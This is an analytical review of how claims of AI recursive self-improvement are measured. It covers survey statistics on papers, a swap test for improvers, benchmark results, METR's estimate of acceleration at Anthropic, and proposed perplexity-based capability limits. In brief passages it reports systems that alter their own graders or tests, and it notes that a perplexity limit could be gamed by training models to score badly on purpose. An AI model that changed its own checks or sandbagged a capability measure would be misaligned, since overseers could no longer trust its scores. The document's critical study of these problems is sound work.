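*Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) distinguishes five claims that papers make about self-improving systems and counts how many papers report the evidence each claim needs.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Papers reporting the main part of it |
|---|---|---|
| The final agent is better than the first | Both agents' scores on tasks unused for any selection, from a grader that doesn't share the errors of the loop's own | 54 of 90 (60%) |
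| Gains accumulate | Scores on one fixed test for each version the loop keeps | 27 of the 45 that claim it |
| The result repeats | At least two full reruns, tested in the same way | 20 of 90 (22%) |
| The improver got better | Earlier and later improvers working from the same start with the same budget | 4 of the 26 that claim it |
| Improvement compounds | Repeated comparisons in which the improver's advantage grows | Not counted |

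The first four claims need only an ordering, provided that the same test scores both sides of each comparison. The last claim needs an interval scale because it is about the size of an advantage.

Chen and colleagues searched for papers that had appeared by 17 October 2026 and used "recursive self-improvement" or a close variant in the title or abstract. Of the 173 they found, 114 ran an improvement loop and reported an experiment, and 90 of those described their own system as recursive self-improvement. Most of the papers were very new, with 106 of the 173 appearing since the start of September.

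The 60% figure is probably too high. A language model did most of the coding, and a person independently coded a random sample of 30 papers. A third reader sided with the person in 174 of the 177 cases where the person and the model disagreed. Twenty-two of the sampled papers described their own systems as recursive self-improvement. Only 45% of those had tested on tasks that had not been used for selection, and 14% had tested two or more reruns. These figures cover only what the papers report, so some teams may have run checks they left out.

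To show why unused tasks matter, Chen and colleagues analysed a loop that never improves its agent. It scores a first agent and 99 changed versions, all equally good, and accepts a version whenever it beats the best score so far. On average, the loop accepts 4.2 changes and ends with a score 2.5 standard errors above its first. If the test has 60 tasks and every version has a 50% chance of passing each one, the false gain is about 16 percentage points. On unused tasks, the final version would on average score no higher than the first. The calculation assumes that errors in the versions' scores are independent. Versions of a real agent often succeed and fail on the same tasks, so the false gain may be smaller in practice.

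Real loops show similar problems. In one robotics system, changes kept passing their tests, yet the robot never completed its target task in 123 rounds. Another system, ECG-RSI, cut the error rate on its feedback data from 39.6% to 21.3% over three rounds. Its gains on outside benchmarks shrank each round, from 13.1 points to 3.0 to 0.4. A designer who had only the feedback data would have missed how little the third round added to benchmark scores.

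Held-out tasks can still overstate improvement if their grader shares a bias with the grader used in the loop. Suppose the agent learns a style that adds 10 undeserved points to its score in the loop, and the held-out grader gives half as much credit for that style. The held-out gain is then 5 points too high. Chen and colleagues write the error as λ times the increase in bias, where λ is the share of the bias that the held-out grader has. Zhou's panel of judges accepted most of the convincing wrong answers, which shows that using a model from another developer doesn't make λ zero.

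In 14 of the 90 papers, the system changes its own grader, rubric or tests. Eight of those papers report no fixed outside reference, so readers can't tell whether scores rose because the agent improved or because the standard changed.

### A swap test for the improver

Of the 26 papers that claim a better improver, 23 report some related comparison, and the proposed method does better in 22 of them. Most of these comparisons can't isolate the improver, because the agent it works on has changed too.

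A *swap test* separates the two. The designer gives the early improver and the late improver each a copy of an early agent and a copy of a late agent to work on, then tests all four results. The scores below are invented.

| Starting agent | Score at the start | After the round-1 improver | After the round-10 improver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round-1 agent | 40% | 50% | 56% |
| Round-10 agent | 70% | 73% | 77% |

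The round-10 improver is better than the round-1 improver, but the round-10 agent is harder to improve. The later improver raises the round-1 agent by 16 points instead of 10, and the round-10 agent by 7 instead of 3. An ordinary run would pair each improver only with the agent from its own round. It would show gains of 10 points in round 1 and 7 in round 10, so the system would seem to have become worse at improving itself.

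The opposite mistake is just as easy to make. If a fixed improver happens to reach an agent with an obvious fault, its next gain will be large, so the run will seem to accelerate even though the improver hasn't changed.

Both improvers need the same budget, and every resulting agent should take the same held-out test, even if the loop normally changes its test each round. Each improver also needs to be run several times. If runs of the same improver vary with a standard deviation of 5 points, the six-point difference in the first row has a standard error of about 4 points with three runs of each improver, and just under 3 points with six.

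In systems such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, agents edit their own code, so the improver is not a separate part. To compare the round-1 and round-10 agents as improvers, a designer could have each edit a copy of the same third agent. Nothing else from earlier rounds should carry over. Chen and colleagues rejected one comparison because the later improver's notes contained parts of solutions, and another because the agent being improved had been carried over along with its improver.

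The four papers that meet the standard give mixed results. In MetaRSI, the updated improver added 7.2 points to a released system, compared with 4.9 for the original. In STOP, the self-improved improver helped with GPT-4 but not with GPT-3.5 or Mixtral. AIDE², which doesn't claim a better improver, ran three searches with each of two improvers. The two improvers ended at 0.780 and 0.782, and the paper calls the result inconclusive.

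Seven of the 26 instead compare a run where the improver changes with one where it stays fixed. This shows whether letting the improver change is worthwhile overall. However, the two runs soon contain different agents, so a difference in their results may not come from a better improver.

### Language models in the improver's role

*CoEvoBench* (Xiao, Wang et al., 2026) had five language models try to improve a much weaker agent. Each model had 24 hours, four graphics processors and $100 for calls to a teacher model. It could retrain the agent's underlying model, rewrite the surrounding code, or do both. It had full access to one set of tasks but received only scores on a second. The finished agent was tested on a third set. The tasks covered five kinds of work, from repairing software to handling customer service, with three runs of each.

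The starting agent, built on a 9-billion-parameter model, averaged 1.1%. GPT-6 Astra raised it to 31.2%, Claude Opus 5 to 24.2%, and Kimi K3 to 7.9%. A ready-made reference agent scored 37.4%. Because the starting point and budget were the same, these results are good evidence that some improvers are better than others, though GPT-6 Astra also used a different command-line program from the rest. The results don't show recursion, since none of the models was improving itself.

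In the runs that improved the agent, the first version the model tried typically accounted for about three-quarters of the total gain. Xiao and colleagues conclude that current models can make a strong first improvement but rarely use the results to find the next one. The slowdown appears in both percentage points and log-odds. An agent that goes from 1% to 24% and then to 31% gains 23 points and then 7, or 3.4 and then 0.35 in log-odds. But the starting agents barely worked, so the first faults may have been the easiest to fix. Giving the partly improved agent to a fresh improver would help to decide between the two explanations.

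### Do the gains carry over to harder tasks?

An improver's gains can also disappear when the tasks become unfamiliar. *SelfImprove-Bench* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with six text-based games. For four of them, a program generates new tasks from a template, a random seed and a difficulty setting from 1 to 5. Three methods each improved an agent on one game at a time while the underlying language model stayed fixed. ACE adds to a written playbook; AHE revises prompts, tools and code; and HyperAgents uses a separate improver to edit the agent's code.

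The table gives the five levels of transfer, with counts from the published scores.

| Level | What the improved agent faces | Cases in which its score rose |
|---|---|---|
| G0 | Tasks it has already played | 10 of 18 |
| G1 | New tasks at the same difficulty | 16 of 18 |
| G2 | Harder tasks from the same game | 14 of 18 |
| G3 | Another game that needs the same main ability | 9 of 18 |
| G4 | A game that needs a different main ability | 5 of 8, HyperAgents only |

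In all four games, all three agents scored lower on tasks generated at the harder setting, both before and after improvement, but the size of the drop varied. AHE's starting agent fell only from 1.11 to 1.07 on Farm, but from 0.67 to 0.30 on Combat. These results support a claim that later tasks are harder, but not that each step adds the same amount of difficulty.

To compare gains across games, Xu and colleagues divide each gain by the distance from the starting score to a reference score:

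headroom closed = (score after − score before) / (reference score − score before).

This index isn't an interval scale either. On replayed tasks from one game, the score of ACE's agent fell from 0.162 to 0.077, which is −10% on the index. AHE's fell about twice as far, from 0.903 to 0.728, but that is −179% because it started so close to the reference. A final score of 100% doesn't always mean perfect play. On Farm, the reference is HyperAgents' own final score, so its 100% means only that it did best of the three.

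The level of transfer can also change which method looks better. On Farm, HyperAgents' agent finished ahead of AHE's at the original difficulty (1.18 to 1.08) but behind it on harder tasks (0.94 to 1.07). AHE's agent had started well ahead on those tasks and slipped slightly, while HyperAgents' had gained, so HyperAgents produced the better improvement despite its lower final score.

### Is Anthropic improving its models twice as fast?

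Claims of acceleration at leading laboratories depend even more on the choice of scale. METR staff examined the AI company Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026, using internal data and about fifteen interviews. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they concluded Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

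METR used points on AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, and measured an increase of 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to more complex work.

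"Twice as fast" is meaningful only if a point near the top of the index represents as much progress as a point lower down. If it represented four-fifths as much, the measured 1.9-fold speedup would really be about 1.5-fold. Ho and colleagues think their related method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks. If AECI has the same bias, it will make the latest models' scores too high and exaggerate the acceleration.

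The shape of the curve is also disputed. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that it also fitted quite well with a jump when Anthropic's Mythos models arrived, followed by progress at 1.63 times the old rate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could show only a single jump, but argues that the unreleased models, which outsiders can't test, rule this out. Including them raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

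Even a real acceleration might not come from AI doing the research. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up. By that estimate, if the pace has risen from 1 to 1.9, other causes alone would have raised it to about 1.2. A later comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024) offers a different explanation. OpenAI's pace of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and coding agents were too weak at the time to have caused this. Anthropic's similar change in late 2025 might be the same step arriving later.

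METR agrees that other causes probably influenced the first part of the acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. But outsiders can't check its reasons for crediting AI with most of the current pace. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers.

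The assessment therefore gives moderate support to the claim that progress sped up, but the public evidence that AI caused the speedup is weaker. It doesn't test whether improvement compounds. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, similarly treats the assessment as strong evidence that AI will fully automate AI research sooner than he had thought, but only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating without more compute. Continued acceleration requires better models to provide more research labour, that labour to produce more useful research, and that research to produce still better models. A shortage of computing power for experiments could limit how much useful research the extra labour produces.

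The size of the speed-up also depends on whether one measures overall capability, algorithmic progress or researchers' labour. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) starts from a doubling in the rate of overall capability progress. Training compute also contributes to capability, but its growth has not sped up, so algorithmic progress has to be perhaps two to three times as fast. Algorithmic progress needs both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, researchers' labour has to grow by the square of that figure, or four to nine times, and by about ten times once the easiest ideas have run out. Cotra calls the last estimate very uncertain. A company could therefore describe the same situation as a speed-up of 2 in capability, 3 in algorithmic progress or 10 in labour.

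### A threshold at a factor of two

This choice of unit matters under Anthropic's safety policy. Cotra explains that one of the policy's thresholds applies when the company observes or expects capabilities to progress twice as fast as they did before AI contributed much to the research, and when AI could plausibly be the cause.

In a public document in August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version of that document. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged that the July models might plausibly have crossed the threshold already. In a stock-market filing in early November, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an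 amended filing on 10 November, it said that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

The measurements can't show whether the factor has reached 2, since METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9 extends well below and well above it. Estimates of 1.97 and 2.03 are practically the same result, though only the second reaches 2.

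### Limits based on predicting text

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. The Next Web, in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), reported their suggested yardstick, which came from the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. It is *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text:

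perplexity = exp( −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ ),

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the i-th word (strictly, token) before seeing it, and N is the number of words. If a model gives every correct word a probability of 1/8, its perplexity is 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words. Lower values are better.

Perplexity has advantages over a changing test because it needs no grader, can't include an impossible task, and can always be measured on new text. But text is partly unpredictable, so perplexity can't keep falling forever, and a small improvement near its minimum could accompany a large change in what the model can do.

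Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's perplexity figures on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). But he argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning.

The Darwin Gödel Machine supports his first objection, because its agent improved while the underlying language model, and therefore its perplexity, stayed the same. The second objection is serious because a limit gives developers a reason to score badly. A developer could train a model to predict ordinary text less well while leaving its other skills intact. Perplexity may still be useful for comparing models before that kind of training, but it can't show on its own how capable an agent is.

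### Is a fixed held-out test enough?

The first four claims in Chen and colleagues' list depend on comparing agents on one fixed test. A designer might therefore decide not to measure the difficulty of the loop's own tasks. Those tasks could change freely while the designer used a test held out from the loop to check whether the agent was improving.

For a short run, a fixed test is the best choice. It avoids nearly every problem of scale described so far, and fixed tests have exposed errors that a changing score hid. A held-out test showed that the Lean proof agent's adjusted scores were misleading, and fixed benchmarks showed that R-Zero's models had started to get worse.

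The objection to fixed tests is that they saturate. If all the tasks are about equally hard, a test is most useful while agents pass between 10% and 90% of them, a range of 4.4 in log-odds. An agent that gains 0.5 in log-odds per round crosses that range in about nine rounds. Varying the tasks' difficulty makes the test last longer, but fewer tasks are informative at any one time. Bot Mutiny notes that METR found Anthropic's own benchmarks increasingly saturated.

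A held-out test can also become unreliable before it saturates. In 11 of the 90 papers, the headline result came from whichever version scored best on the evaluation benchmark. Using the benchmark to select the version probably made the reported score too high.

For a longer run, a designer can add a second, harder held-out test while the first can still distinguish stronger agents from weaker ones, and link the two sets of scores using agents that take both tests. This requires far fewer comparisons than measuring the difficulty of every round's tasks.

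An agent's rising score on a held-out test doesn't show that the loop's own evaluation got harder, because the agent could have improved by practising on tasks of constant difficulty. To show that it did get harder, a designer has to compare the old and new evaluations directly.

### What to report

The table lists six things readers need to judge a claim, with examples from a hypothetical coding system that ran for ten rounds.

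| Item | What its designers might state | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | We fitted task difficulties from all agents' results, and claim only that the test got harder, not that progress sped up | Readers may treat an ordering as a measure of speed |
| Reference group | The round-10 test was harder for three of our agents and two outside models | One agent's weakness may look like general difficulty |
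| Anchor | Every version took the same 300 held-out tasks, with the same grader, and we never used them for selection | Scores from different rounds may not be comparable |
| Validity checks | We reviewed 50 of the failed tasks and found that 4 were broken | Broken tasks may account for the added difficulty |
| Reruns | Five full runs gained 6, 8, 9, 11 and 15 points | One lucky run may look typical |
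| Budget | Each run used 20 million tokens, and so did a control that kept the first improver | The gain may come from spending more on the search |

Only 37% of the 90 papers compare their system with an alternative given the same budget. If the designers also claim a better improver, they should add a swap test and report its result, even if inconclusive. Full reruns can be impractical when each one trains a model or takes weeks. In that case, Chen and colleagues recommend that the designers limit their claim to the single run they carried out.
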